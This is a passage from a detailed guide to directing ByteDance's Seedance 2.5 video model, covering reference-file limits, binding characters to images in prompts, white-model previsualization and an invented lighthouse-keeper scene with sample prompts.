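# Seedance 2.5 in film and animation: references, white models, green screen and editing

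## What the controls do and the film terms behind them

Seedance 2.5 is a video-generation model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It produces clips of up to 30 seconds with sound. It is closed-weight, meaning ByteDance runs it as a service and does not release the trained network for download. A user can direct it with only a written instruction (the prompt), but a prompt leaves much of a shot open. For more control, the user can also supply images, video and audio, or have the model change or continue an existing clip.

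A written description might say that two actors walk toward each other, pass and walk on while the camera circles them. The camera could move clockwise or anticlockwise, through a quarter turn or a full one, at knee height or from above, and the actors could pass at any moment. Left and right also become unreliable as the camera moves. An actor who starts out walking left to right on screen will be walking right to left once the camera has travelled halfway round, even though she never turned. A writer can add the arc, the speed, the second at which the actors pass and who is nearer the lens, but the resulting paragraph will be hard to turn back into one particular shot.

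ByteDance's tests of the previous version give some idea of the difficulty. In the company's technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026) by De Chen, Liyang Chen, Xin Chen and colleagues, evaluators scored six models from 1 to 5 on animating a still image with an advanced camera movement. Seedance 2.0 averaged 2.71 for motion and 3.14 for following the prompt, and no model beat 3.14 on any measure. Some of the low scores are presumably due to weak generation rather than weak wording, but the scores can't show how much.

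A white model is a video of untextured 3D shapes that supplies most of what the text prompt lacks. In it, two plain figures walk their paths while a virtual camera moves in a circle, so nobody has to describe the camera's path in words. Photographs of the actors supply faces and clothes, and a recording can supply a voice. If only the colour of a coat is wrong in the generated take, an edit can change it. The user still needs text to identify which figure is which person and to describe what happens between them. In 凤凰网科技's *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了* (2026), a Chinese commentator describes the older routine as putting the camera into words, getting it wrong and generating again, which took time and money each round.

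ByteDance's research division, Seed, concedes in its launch post, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), that complex motion and scenes with several interacting subjects still need work. This shot of two people brushing past each other involves both. Even with the white model, I expect their paths to come out more reliably than the contact between them.

### From noise to frames

*Seedance 1.0* (2025), ByteDance's technical report on the first version, is the fullest public account of how a Seedance model works. The principle is probably still the same, though the details have surely changed since.

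A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. In training, engineers take a real clip *x*, mix random noise *ε* into it, and train the network to estimate from the mixture what to remove. In one common form the mixture is

*z* = (1 − *t*)·*x* + *t*·*ε*

where *t* runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise), and the network learns to estimate *ε* − *x*, the direction leading from clip to noise. To generate, the software starts from pure noise at *t* = 1, computes that direction, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats until *t* reaches 0. There was no clip underneath the noise to recover, so the result is a new one that resembles the training material.

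The noise covers the whole clip, so the frames take shape together rather than one after another. In Seedance 1.0, some layers of the network relate the parts of a single frame to each other, and other layers relate frames across time. Doing this on raw pixels would take too much computation, so an encoder first compresses the video by a factor of 4 in time and 16 in both height and width, storing 48 numbers at each remaining position. With three colour values per pixel, that leaves 48 / (3 × 4 × 16 × 16), or one sixty-fourth, of the original numbers. A clip of 121 frames at 864 by 480 pixels shrinks to a grid of 31 by 54 by 30 positions. A decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels.

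(ByteDance advertises 30 seconds "in a single pass", and 凤凰网科技 takes this to mean one run through the network. In a diffusion model it would normally take several. The useful meaning is that nobody has to stitch shorter clips together.)

Conditioning is any input that enters the network alongside the noise and shifts its estimate. *Seedance 1.0* describes two stages for text. A language model first rewrites the user's prompt as a detailed caption of the kind the video model saw in training, so the user's exact words don't reach the video model directly. An encoder then turns the caption into tokens, numerical units that the network processes together with the units of the picture.

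For images, the designers stack clean frames next to the noisy ones and add a mask of ones and zeros that marks which frames are given. The network can then work from a clean first frame if there is one. If no frames are given, blanks fill the space and the task becomes plain text-to-video. The same arrangement could in principle hold a last frame too. Video can be used as input in a similar way. Seedance 1.0 generates video at 480p, and a second model then raises the resolution. The second model receives the enlarged low-resolution video stacked beside its noise, so every new frame has a blurred counterpart to follow.

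A white model seems well suited to that last method because it shows the positions and camera view in each frame. A photograph of an actor's face doesn't seem suited to it, because the photograph doesn't correspond to any particular frame of the output. Other models often add the photograph's tokens to the sequence so that the model can use them for every frame. ByteDance has not explained which method Seedance 2.5 uses for white models or photographs.

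Conditioning makes some results much more likely than others but guarantees none of them. *How To Use Seedance 2.5* (2026), the official prompting guide, was edited by BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud business for customers abroad, and published by fal, a company that hosts AI models. The guide warns that images used as keyframes fix the order of events and the main states without reproducing every frame, and that actions may slightly overrun their timestamp ranges. For timing exact to the frame, Runway, a video-generation company that also offers ByteDance's model, advises users to cut the finished clip themselves.

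Conditions can also conflict. In a test by ByteDance's evaluators, Seedance 2.0 scored 2.71 out of 5 for preserving a first frame when it also had to follow the motion in a video. Kling 3 Omni, a competitor from the Chinese company Kuaishou, scored 4.31. Kling kept the frame almost unchanged, but its motion was less convincing.

### What ByteDance has disclosed about the design

The next version added sound. Its December report, *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), describes a diffusion transformer with one branch for picture, one for sound, and a joint module that passes information between them during generation. In the circling shot, this exchange should keep the sound of the footsteps in time with the feet. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), dated 12 February, then announced a "unified multimodal audio-video joint generation architecture" that takes text, images, audio and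 video as input.

That phrase is almost all that is public about the architecture. A technical report on 2.0 came out in April 2026, but it goes straight from the introduction to evaluation, with no section on architecture. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, lists 2.0's architecture, parameter count, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The article highlights one further word from ByteDance's launch announcement, "sparse", which now mostly means that only part of the network is active for any one piece of input.

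There appears to be no technical report for Seedance 2.5. ByteDance Seed says in its launch post that the model builds on the 2.0 architecture, and calls it an "audio-video joint generation model" on the project page, *Seedance 2.5*. Its predecessors were diffusion models, so it is fairly safe to infer that 2.5 is too. No public information shows what ByteDance changed inside the model to improve its handling of white models or green screens, so outside explanations of why a particular control fails are mostly guesswork.

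### From preview to outside services

ByteDance previewed Seedance 2.5 on 23 June 2026 at a Beijing conference held by its cloud division, Volcano Engine. According to The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model*, selected businesses already had a test version, and the public launch was planned for early July.

The launch came about four weeks later than that. On 30 July, DoNews' *Seedance2.5*, a Chinese news site's page of dated items on the model, reported that the model would launch the next day. It said that Pika and other platforms outside China would join immediately, and that the API, which lets other companies' software call the model, would open about a week later. ByteDance did launch the model on 31 July, on its own services Jimeng and Doubao. 第一财经's *字节跳动发布新一代视频创作模型Seedance 2.5* (2026) reported the same day that the API was still to come.

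Seedance 2.5 therefore became generally available on outside services in August, and the BytePlus guide on fal is dated 7 August. But Luma AI's *Seedance 2.5 Prompting Guide* (2026) is dated 30 July, which fits the report that some foreign platforms had access from the start. Cloudflare is among the other companies that now host the model.

The 4K output promised in June took longer. DoNews dates the 4K version to 24 October, initially on trial with some film and television companies, along with a draft mode for cheap 480p previews. By 23 November an outside service offered both, according to Scenario's *Seedance 2.5* (2026). Reviews from August therefore describe a model without either feature.

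### Four ways of working

Runway sorts the model's uses into four modes, and the division holds across services even where the labels differ.

To generate a new clip from references, the user supplies files and states what the model should take from each, such as a face from an image or a camera movement from a video. A request can include up to 50 files. To fix first and last frames, the user supplies an opening image, with or without a closing one, and describes the action that starts from the opening image. Editing changes something in a source video, such as an object, the background or a voice. Extending adds footage before or after the source video.

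| Way of working | What the user supplies | Shape of the picture | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating from references | Prompt plus images, video or audio | User's choice | User's choice |
| Fixing first and last frames | Prompt plus one or two images | From the first image | User's choice |
| Editing | Prompt plus source video | From the source video | From the source video, within about 0.3 seconds |
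| Extending | Prompt plus source video | From the source video | User's choice |

These ways of using the model can be combined. For example, replacing an actor in a source video with a person from a photograph is an edit that uses a reference. How freely they combine depends partly on the service. On Scenario, the model infers the mode from the inputs and the prompt, but a user who fills the first-frame slot cannot also add reference images. In the guide on fal, BytePlus suggests uploading the frame as an ordinary reference instead and stating in the first line of the prompt that it is the first frame. Runway returns an extension as a separate clip containing only the new footage, which the user must join to the original.

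ByteDance's scores for Seedance 2.0 suggest that the four controls were not equally strong. The model scored 3.18 out of 5 for matching a subject shown in a picture and 2.64 out of 5 for copying the motion in a video. In editing, it scored 3.75 out of 5 for consistency, which includes how well it left the rest of the clip alone, and 2.20 out of 3 for carrying out the edit, slightly behind two Kling models.

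In ByteDance's own evaluations, Seedance 2.0 scored 2.88 out of 3 for continuing a story from an existing clip, but only 1.93 for extending a clip seamlessly. Google's Veo 3.1 scored 2.78 for seamless extension, though it could extend only videos it had made itself. The launch post for 2.5 gives no comparable figures, so the evidence for the improvements ByteDance claims comes from its examples and from outside tests.

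### Film terms and the three names for a white model

Several of these controls borrow techniques and terms from ordinary film practice. *Previsualization* is a rough version of a shot, now often in simple 3D, used to plan the shot before filming or final animation. *Blocking* is where the subjects stand and how they move. In the example, the crossing is blocking and the circle is camera movement.

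A *plate* is footage filmed to be combined with other images, such as an empty street to which an artist will later add a crashed aeroplane. *Compositing* means combining such separately made layers into one picture. For an actor filmed against a green screen, it usually begins with keying, which separates her from the backdrop and produces a matte, a greyscale image of how opaque she is at each pixel. A compositor can then leave the actor's pixels unchanged, whereas Seedance generates the whole frame anew, including the actor.

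A white model is, in effect, a previsualization that the video model can follow. ByteDance has three English names for it. In one prompt in the launch post, ByteDance Seed uses two of them, telling the model to take the camera and blocking from "@Clay Render 1" and to render "the white model" as a 3D animated short. The project page uses "white-model control", and BytePlus uses "blockout" throughout its guide. The Chinese term, 白模, literally means "white model", although 凤凰网科技 describes the object as greyish, like modelling clay.

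To 3D artists, a blockout is normally a rough arrangement of stand-in shapes, while a clay render shows a finished model in one plain material. BytePlus covers both by distinguishing coarse blockouts from fine ones.

The Next Web's early coverage added to the confusion by describing a "3D white-box preview" that let creators generate low-fidelity animations before paying for a full render. That description is closer to October's draft mode. With the white-model control that ByteDance launched in July, the user makes the rough animation and the model works from it. The user has to supply the animation as video, since Scenario lists no input for 3D files, so the model gets no geometry or camera data from the 3D software. It has to infer depth, scale and the camera's path from the frames.

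## Choosing reference files and stating what each is for

A reference file can supply something that is hard to describe in words, such as a particular face or walk. But a photograph of a woman in a kitchen also contains a coat, a stove, a camera angle and a colour scheme, and the file doesn't indicate which of these the user wants. The user has to state that in the prompt, which takes more writing as the number of files grows.

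### How many files and how many seconds

One Seedance 2.5 request can include up to 50 files: 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips. Seedance 2.0 accepted up to 9 images, 3 videos and 3 audio clips, according to the documentation of Comfy, a program for connecting AI models into workflows. Runware, a company that hosts the model, lists limits of 10, 5 and 5 for Seedance 2.5 Flash, a cheaper version.

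| Type | Most per request | Limits on each file | BytePlus's recommended range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 30 | Under 30 MB, 300 to 6,000 pixels a side | 1 to 8 distinct subjects |
| Videos | 10, totalling 30 seconds | About 2 to 30 seconds, up to 200 MB, 24 to 60 frames a second | 1 to 5 distinct subjects, 5 to 10 seconds per subject video |
| Audio | 10, totalling 30 seconds | About 2 to 30 seconds, up to 15 MB | Only sounds the task needs |

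Two hosts' technical pages, fal's *Seedance 2.5 Reference to Video* and Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 Reference-to-Video*, list the limits on each file. BytePlus's own guide gives 4K as the largest image size, so shrinking bigger artwork to 4K is probably safer. Atlas Cloud also rejects images more than two and a half times as wide as they are high, so animators would have to crop the very long backgrounds they paint for panning shots.

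The 30-second limit on video applies both to each file and to all the videos combined. According to fal's technical page, each video must last between 1.8 and 30.2 seconds, and all of them together can last at most 30.2. Atlas Cloud and EmpirioLabs, another host, also state both limits, in round numbers. The BytePlus guide on fal sets a limit of 30 seconds for all the videos combined and a separate 30 seconds for audio, as does Cloudflare. Runway allows "10 videos (30s max each)", which taken literally would permit 300 seconds, and Apiframe, which resells access to the model, also gives only a limit per file. Runway and Apiframe have most likely left out the combined limit.

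Reference videos share a total allowance of 30 seconds, so ten videos can average at most three seconds each. At the length BytePlus recommends, the allowance covers three to six videos, and a single 30-second white model uses all of it.

BytePlus mostly bases its recommended ranges on the number of subjects, and one subject can have several files. Eight characters with three views each would need 24 images and still be within the range. Users can try 9 to 12 subjects in images, or 6 to 10 in video and audio, but BytePlus warns results may become less stable. If more than five subjects need several views, it suggests a separate image for each view, because collages are usually less stable. For an edit, it recommends only one to five reference images.

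A prompt can reach its character limit before all the file slots are used. Runware accepts 10,000 characters, but Cloudflare accepts only 2,000. Dividing Cloudflare's limit among 50 files gives each one 40 characters, about enough for "Use @Image 12 for the red coat only", and leaves no room to describe the story.

Results also depend on what the user wants from a file. In *OmniVBench* (2026), an outside benchmark of video generation from references, Seedance 2.5 did particularly well on fidelity to the supplied files. But the models in the test generally scored lower, or less evenly, when they had to take motion, style, structure or a story from a reference, or combine several references. Copying a character's face from a drawing will therefore probably work better than copying her walk from a video.

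### Binding each subject to its file

BytePlus's procedure starts with a separate line for each character, product and prop. Each line gives the subject a name and links it to a file, as in "Jonas corresponds to @Image 3", and the rest of the prompt uses that name.

BytePlus warns against writing "@Images 1 through 4 define four characters respectively." "Respectively" needs two lists in the same order, and this sentence contains only one. If the prompt later mentions a conservator, a registrar, an installer and a guide, there are 24 ways to pair them with the four pictures. The model may match some of them by their clothes, but clothes do little to distinguish two people in similar overalls.

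Even when a model encodes each reference image separately, the prompt still needs to say what each one is for. *MSR* (2026) describes a different video model that takes several references. An early version joined the images into a kind of video, but its encoder was built for related frames and the images showed unrelated people. The later version encodes each image separately, yet still relies on the prompt for each image's role and action. BytePlus likewise tells Seedance 2.5 users not to leave it to the model to match references to roles.

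*MultiRef-Compass* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark partly by staff of the rival Kling team, lists ways a model can misread its references. It may turn several views of one person into several people, swap two characters' identities, let one character's features leak into another, or give a line of dialogue to the wrong speaker. Objects and animals need their own lines in the prompt too, since *MultiBinder* (2026) found the same kind of leakage between a teapot and a cup, and between a cat and a dog.

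When several images show one thing from different sides, BytePlus says so in every line. In its example with four images of a desk lamp, each line refers to "the same folding desk lamp", and a closing sentence requires that only one lamp appear.

Runware's guide to multimodal references adds some practical rules:

- A tag follows the file's position in the upload, whatever the file's name. If a picture moves from third to fifth place, every "@Image3" in the prompt now points at something else.
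- If a tag points to a file that isn't there, the model silently drops the clause containing it.
- Names belong in the prompt. The model treats a name written on a portrait as part of the picture and may print it in the video.
- Portraits without role names tend to blend into averaged faces.

Runware also says that the model best preserves the identity of subjects in the earliest images, so it advises putting the lead character first. It offers no test results for this, but following the advice takes no extra work. The notation varies slightly between hosts. Replicate uses "[Image1]", while most others use an @ sign.

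### What to take and what to ignore

The same line should say which features to use and which to leave out if they might carry over unintentionally. In one of BytePlus's examples, a portrait supplies a potter's face, hair and apron but not the background. A second image supplies the studio but not the people, and a video supplies the pace of the hand movements but not the person making them.

Runway publishes a longer example, an advertisement for a running shoe. One image supplies the runner and the dawn light, and the prompt tells the model to ignore the wide avenue behind him, including its tall buildings and shuttered shops. It then describes the suburban street that should appear instead. This second step is easy to forget. If a prompt only removes the avenue, the model still has to put something there. (Runway elsewhere recommends "positive" language, but its own prompt is full of exclusions.)

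A cleaner reference file needs fewer instructions about what to leave out. Runware prefers portraits on plain backdrops, because a real setting in a photograph tends to show up in the generated video.

The guidance on Dreamina, ByteDance's consumer site, is much less careful. Its *Seedance 2.5 50 Multimodal References Guide* offers prompts to copy that call for "50 multimodal references" without giving any file a role. Anyone who used them unchanged would leave the role of every file to the model.

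If a reference video already shows the movement accurately, BytePlus advises naming what to inherit from it, such as the motion or the camera path, without describing the action again. The video and the written description both influence the result, and they rarely match in every detail. For example, the video might show a woman setting down a lantern with her left hand in two seconds, while the prompt describes her placing it "slowly" with her right. The model would then follow one or the other, or produce a mixture.

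Describing an action that a reference video already shows could cause trouble, even if the description is accurate. In Seedance 1.0, a language model expanded the user's prompt before the video model received it. If Seedance 2.5 still does this, the expansion might add a speed or posture to "she puts down the lantern" that contradicts the video. White models still need the action described, however.

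### Grouping files and choosing them by scene

BytePlus next sorts the lines into characters, props, places, and motion and sound. Sorting makes a missing file easier to notice and is a convenient point to record who owns what. In BytePlus's museum example, a sample case belongs only to the conservator and a record board only to the registrar. Another line forbids the model from swapping appearances, clothes, actions, positions or dialogue among the four characters.

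A character with several reference files and more than one scene also gets a profile. The conservator's profile lists one image for her appearance, another for her case, two videos for her movements, and the two rooms she works in. It also excludes the registrar's board. A character with one image and one scene hardly needs a profile.

The last step is to list each scene's subjects, files, action and end state. One of BytePlus's end states puts the case beside the conservator's right hand, "on the left side of the frame". Giving both directions is sensible because the right hand of someone facing the camera appears on the left of the picture.

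BytePlus stresses choosing the right material for each scene rather than showing everything at once. Scenario recommends much the same layout as BytePlus, with a block of references followed by a timed list of shots. BytePlus's guide doesn't compare results with and without these steps, so it is hard to know how much each one contributes.

### The 18-image concert prompt

ByteDance Seed's launch post includes a prompt for a 30-second classical concert with 18 reference images:

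| Images | Role | Position or action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concert hall | Seen whole, from above, in the opening shot |
| 2 | Pianist | At the piano, playing the first notes |
| 3 and 4 | Cello and violin, one image each | The camera passes across them as they play |
| 5 | Lead vocalist | Walks to the front of the stage, sings, catches the eye of the front row |
| 6 to 10 | Rest of the orchestra | At the sides and rear |
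| 11 to 14 | Choir | At the back of the stage, joining in later |
| 15 to 18 | Audience seating | The audience smiles, nods and applauds |

The last three rows look like the wording BytePlus warns against. They are less risky here because the story doesn't depend on where each singer stands, so two choir members could change places and the shot would still work. The soloists each get their own image, and only the vocalist "must strictly follow" hers. Runway's chase scene with twelve images works similarly. Its prompt assigns files to the fox, the street and the police, while the other nine show loot that spills from a bag.

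The concert prompt still leaves a good deal open by the standards of BytePlus's guide, which came out a week later. It contains no exclusions, and "Reference @Image 3 for the cello" could mean the instrument or the person playing it. Whether it stays within the recommended eight subjects depends on whether the orchestra, choir and audience count as one subject each or every image adds another person. ByteDance Seed doesn't say how many attempts the clip took, so the example is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence that 18 images work reliably.

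### Keyframes, storyboards and sound alone

Some images define a moment in the clip, and their order matters as much as their content. A keyframe sequence is a set of separate images showing successive states of one action. BytePlus tells users to start with "Use @Image 1 through @Image 4 as keyframes in this order" and then describe each state on its own line. Referring to the images as a range causes no confusion here because they are numbered in the order of events.

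In BytePlus's example, a paper aeroplane lies on a desk, a hand lifts it, and it flies past a window and lands on a bookshelf. The first and last images should have the same aspect ratio, or the last one may come out stretched. If the sequence also needs a separate character image, the keyframes go in as ordinary references, as a first frame would.

A storyboard grid puts many panels into one image. It suits a series of different shots and conveys their order and rough composition without fixing the details. BytePlus recommends at most 15 panels, which would mean two seconds a shot in a 30-second video. The drawings should be simple, with as little text as possible. The prompt gives the reading order, describes each shot and tells the model not to copy the line-drawing style. Characters still need their own reference images. For one continuous action, BytePlus finds separate keyframes easier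 to match than panels in a grid.

Audio can also be the only input, which Seedance 2.0 did not allow. Cloudflare doesn't require a prompt in that case. According to Atlas Cloud, a single music track, voice recording or sound effect can set the pace and beat of the pictures and the lip movements. Without an image, though, the model has to generate everything on screen from scratch.

Animators who record dialogue before they draw will probably get more from combining a voice clip with a character image. In one of Runware's examples, a portrait supplies the speaker and a recording supplies her voice and words. Like a photograph, an audio file needs a stated role, because the user may want only part of it, such as the voice without the words or the rhythm without the tune.

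### A three-character scene, first badly written and then corrected

In this invented scene for an animated film, a lighthouse keeper lights a lantern during a storm and hands it to her nephew while a postwoman looks on. The production has eleven files:

| File | Contents | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Images 1 and 2 | Marit, the keeper, from the front and from her left | |
| Image 3 | Jonas, her nephew | |
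| Image 4 | Ines, the postwoman, beside a bicycle | |
| Image 5 | A brass lantern with green glass | |
| Image 6 | The kitchen, with two people by the stove | |
| Image 7 | The stairwell | |
| Video 1 | Hands setting down a lantern and lighting it | 6 seconds |
| Video 2 | A camera moving slowly forward through an office | 8 seconds |
| Audio 1 | Marit's actor reading an unrelated line | 7 seconds |
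| Audio 2 | Wind | 10 seconds |

These files use 14 of the 30 seconds of video and 17 of the 30 seconds of audio, and they include four distinct subjects if the lantern counts as one. The characters are drawings and Video 1 shows only hands because some hosts reject real faces.

A hurried prompt might read:

```
@Images 1 through 4 define the three characters.
Use the other images for the lantern and the locations.
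Use the videos for movement and the audio for sound.
The keeper slowly sets down the lantern with her right hand,
lights it and gives it to the boy while the postwoman watches.
Then she follows him upstairs. Someone says {Hold it level.}
```

The first line lists four images for three people, so the model has to identify two of them as Marit. If it doesn't, it may put two keepers in the kitchen. "She" could be Marit or Ines. The prompt doesn't exclude the bicycle or the strangers by the stove, and the model could take the camera movement from either video. The performer in Video 1 uses her left hand, which contradicts the prompt. The model could also have Marit speak the unrelated line from Audio 1, or give her voice to Jonas.

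The corrected version follows BytePlus's order:

```
CHARACTERS
Marit corresponds to @Image 1 (front view) and @Image 2 (left side).
Both show the same woman. Use her face, grey plait and yellow oilskin.
Jonas corresponds to @Image 3. Use his face, red hair and striped jumper.
Ines corresponds to @Image 4. Use her face, blue uniform and cap.
Do not use the bicycle.
Never show more than one Marit, one Jonas or one Ines.
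Do not exchange their faces, clothes, positions or voices.
```

PROP
The Lantern corresponds to @Image 5.
Use its shape, brass body and green glass. There is only one lantern.

PLACES
The Kitchen corresponds to @Image 6. Use the room, stove and light.
Do not use the two people by the stove.
The Stairwell corresponds to @Image 7. Use the steps, walls and light.

MOTION AND SOUND
@Video 1 defines how Marit sets down and lights the Lantern.
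Do not use its clothes, table or room.
@Video 2 defines the camera movement in Scene 1.
Do not use anything it shows.
@Audio 1 defines the sound of Marit's voice. Do not use its words.
@Audio 2 defines the wind outside in both scenes.

Marit's appearance comes from @Image 1 and @Image 2, her voice from @Audio 1, and her hand movement from @Video 1. She wears the oilskin in both scenes and never wears the postal cap.

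SCENE 1, ABOUT 14 SECONDS
Use Marit, Jonas, Ines, the Lantern, the Kitchen and both videos.
Marit stands behind the table, Jonas at the left of the frame
and Ines by the door on the right.
Marit lights the Lantern and slides it across to Jonas.
The camera moves as she lights it, then stays still.
In British English, Marit says quietly: {Hold it level.}
End state: Jonas holds the Lantern in both hands.
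Ines is still by the door.

SCENE 2, ABOUT 6 SECONDS
Use Marit, Jonas, the Lantern and the Stairwell.
Jonas climbs the steps with the Lantern and Marit follows.
End state: both have left the frame and the steps are dark.

STYLE
Hand-painted 2D animation with visible brushwork.
No music and no text on screen.
```

The prompt still includes Marit lighting the lantern, to establish when it happens, but leaves how she does it to Video 1. The curly brackets mark speech in BytePlus's notation, and BytePlus advises naming the language before any line that isn't in Chinese. BytePlus's guide uses angle brackets for both subjects' names and sound effects, so plain capitalised names seem less ambiguous.

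The two videos, which total 14 seconds, add little to the price on fal. It charges for seconds of reference video as well as seconds of output, but cuts the rate by 40% when a request includes video. At 720p, this 20-second clip would cost about $9.65 with the videos and $9.46 without them. On Runway, the videos would raise the price from 600 credits to 810.

The corrected prompt runs to roughly 1,900 characters. On Cloudflare, that leaves room for perhaps one more character.

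## Directing a shot with a white model

In the lighthouse scene, the camera movement came from a clip of an office that happened to contain a slow move forward. Most planned shots have no such clip. With a white model, the user makes the clip, and first decides how much to build.

### Coarse and fine white models

A coarse white model uses simple shapes, such as a cylinder for a person and a box for a cart, because all that matters is where they go and when. According to BytePlus's guide on fal, such a video can set the subjects' paths and positions, the order in which they enter and leave, the camera's path and speed, the cuts, and changes in the light. It can also supply sound, so an animator could add rough dialogue and ask Seedance to keep its rhythm. Seedance then has to generate the bodies, faces and gestures.

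A fine white model contains complete characters, props or scenery. It leaves mainly the surfaces, light and style to generate.

| | Coarse white model | Fine white model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | Paths, blocking, camera, cuts, timing | All of these, plus the form and poses of the subjects |
| Leaves to Seedance | Bodies, gestures, faces, materials, style | Materials, colours, surface detail, style |
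| Preparation | Simple shapes with animated paths and an animated camera | Finished models with complete animation |
| Main job of the prompt | Say what each shape stands for | Say what to keep and how to re-render it |

BytePlus gives an example of each. In the coarse one, a tall cylinder and a rectangular block move through an empty space, and the prompt turns them into a museum guide pushing a display cart. The guide then stops and opens the cart's clear cover. The block has no cover, so that action comes entirely from the text. The fine example is a kinetic sculpture with three rings that turn in relation to each other while the camera circles. Cylinders and boxes couldn't show how the rings move relative to each other, and it would be hard to describe in words too. The prompt keeps the sculpture's structure and changes its grey surfaces to brass and blue glass.

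BytePlus advises adding arms, wings and other appendages to a white model only if they are fully animated, because otherwise the motion may be stiff or Seedance may misread the structure. The likely reason is that a mannequin gliding along with its arms at its sides gives wrong information about how the arms move, whereas a cylinder gives none and leaves Seedance free to generate an ordinary walk. An animator who has no time to animate the arms should therefore delete them.

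Dreamina's *Turn GPT-6 Astra Blender Scenes into Videos with Seedance 2.5* sounds more relaxed, inviting users to skip rigging (fitting a model with a movable skeleton), weight painting (setting how far each bone pulls the surface around it) and keyframes. Skipping the first two is fine for cylinders and buildings. But keyframes are the recorded positions between which the software fills in movement, so a scene without them usually doesn't move. Such a scene could set the layout of a shot but not its timing.

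Directors can choose between a coarse and a fine white model by considering which results they would reject. A coarse model is enough if the character must reach the door at second five but any natural walk will do. The model needs to be fine if the character's silhouette is already approved or a machine has to keep its parts. Animation studios often have something in between, such as a finished set with rough characters. BytePlus offers no template for that mixture, but the prompt could ask Seedance to preserve the structure of the set and replace the form of the characters.

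### Building and rendering the scene

Any 3D program that can render a video works. Besides the subjects, the scene needs some fixed objects, because Seedance has to infer the camera's movement from the frames.

An example in Runware's guide to motion transfer shows why. A grey armchair stands on a turntable on a plain grey stage, and the prompt refers to both "turntable motion" and a "camera path". On an empty stage, a turning chair and a circling camera look almost the same. The main clue is the shading, which stays in place on screen if the chair turns but moves with the chair if the camera circles. This ambiguity matters little in an advertisement for one armchair, but in a shot of a person standing in a street, the street should move behind her only if the camera does. A few posts, a wall or a doorway on the stage would show which kind of movement is intended.

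Rotation has a similar problem. A smooth grey wheel looks the same whether it rolls or slides, so it needs spokes or a notch.

The subjects and camera should move at the speed intended for the finished shot. The output length, which the user sets separately, should match the white model's, or Seedance will have to stretch the action or drop part of it. Runware also recommends matching the aspect ratio, since a landscape source and a portrait output pull Seedance towards two different compositions. It warns that motion blur, low light and shake make the motion less clear. These are easy to avoid in a 3D program, with even lighting and the blur switched off.

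The next step is to remove the things a 3D program displays only for the animator, including path lines, coordinate axes, the handles that move a character, and the camera frustum (a pyramid-shaped outline of what the camera can see). BytePlus gives this instruction for fine white models, but it makes sense for coarse ones too, where a path line could easily look like a rope or a rail. A normal render leaves these things out, but a quick capture of the working window may include them.

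A white model can also contain cuts. With BytePlus's prompt template for coarse white models, the generated video can keep each cut and the composition before and after it, so a filmmaker can plan several shots in one reference video. That video still counts toward the 30-second combined limit for all reference videos.

### The Blender and Maya plugins

Dreamina offers a plugin called Clay Renderer for Blender, a free 3D program. The user renders the scene from a panel inside Blender and clicks "Upload to Dreamina", which loads the video as a reference on Dreamina's website. The user then writes the prompt there, adds other references, selects Seedance 2.5 and generates the clip.

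The plugin therefore saves the user from having to export, find and upload a video, but it sends only the rendered video, not the 3D scene. Dreamina's documentation doesn't mention directly importing Blender's .blend files or the common 3D formats FBX, OBJ and GLB, or syncing changes back to Blender. If the camera is too low, the user has to move it in Blender, then render and upload the video again. If Seedance adds a staircase to the set, it appears only in the finished clip, not in the Blender scene.

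Maya, a commercial program common in film animation, also has a plugin. 中金在线's *华策、柠萌、完美世界影视率先体验Seedance 2.5，携手即梦探索AI影像创作新可能* (2026) reported on 11 August that Jimeng, Dreamina's Chinese sister site, had launched Maya and Blender plugins along with the model. It reads much like a press release, but AIX财经's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？* (2026), a hands-on test, had mentioned both plugins nine days earlier.

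Neither article describes how the Maya plugin sends a shot to Seedance. *Maya 3D Model to AI Video*, Dreamina's page for Maya users outside China, doesn't mention a plugin and instructs them to upload a white model exported from Maya. The plugin most likely also sends a rendered video, since Seedance has no documented input for 3D files.

Both Dreamina pages include comments from users praising how closely the results followed their layouts. The comments are dated 14 January to 15 June on the Blender page and 16 May to 17 July on the Maya page. Seedance 2.5 launched on 31 July, so they are not evidence about the released model. Dreamina also suggests that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could build the Blender scene, but acknowledges that it has not tested that combination.

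### Telling Seedance what each shape is

Once the video is ready, BytePlus gives each shape its own line in the prompt, such as "The tall cylinder in @Video 1 corresponds to <Guide>". This works like binding a character to a photograph, but it matters more here because a grey cylinder has no hair or clothes to identify it. If all the shapes are grey, they should differ in form or size, or the prompt will have to identify them by position.

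The user then lists in the prompt which properties to inherit and which to drop. The guide's coarse example keeps the walking path, the cart's direction, the camera and the cuts, and drops the grey geometry and the empty scene.

Appearance comes from reference images. Runware warns that with only a reference video, Seedance keeps the motion but makes up a new face, product and clothing on every run. The image also has to suit the movement. In another of Runware's examples, a cartoon fox performs a human dancer's routine convincingly, partly because both stand upright and have two arms. With a very different body, Seedance would have to invent how the movement translates. This mainly concerns fine white models, because simple shapes such as cylinders have no arm movements to transfer.

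The prompt still needs to describe the action, because a cylinder moving towards a door could represent someone strolling, limping or carrying a tray. It usually doesn't need to describe the camera, because the white model already shows how the camera moves. One of Dreamina's ready-made Maya prompts instructs Seedance to keep the exact spacing and timing of three characters crossing a courtyard, then adds "a slow tracking camera". If the camera in the white model stands still, the prompt contradicts it.

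In 市象's *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？* (2026), an employee of an animation company in Hangzhou said their team found version 2.5 stricter than 2.0. The older model filled in the gaps in vague descriptions, whereas the new one followed them closely, and the results were disappointing when the prompt didn't specify camera position, light and pose. A white model sets the camera position, and a detailed one also sets the pose. Lighting is easier to forget, and the prompt has to specify it unless the grey render already contains the intended lighting.

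### A 12-second shot from grey shapes to prompt

Marit, the lighthouse keeper, and Ines, the postwoman, meet again in this invented shot. They walk towards each other along a harbour wall at dusk, pass and walk on, while the camera travels halfway round them.

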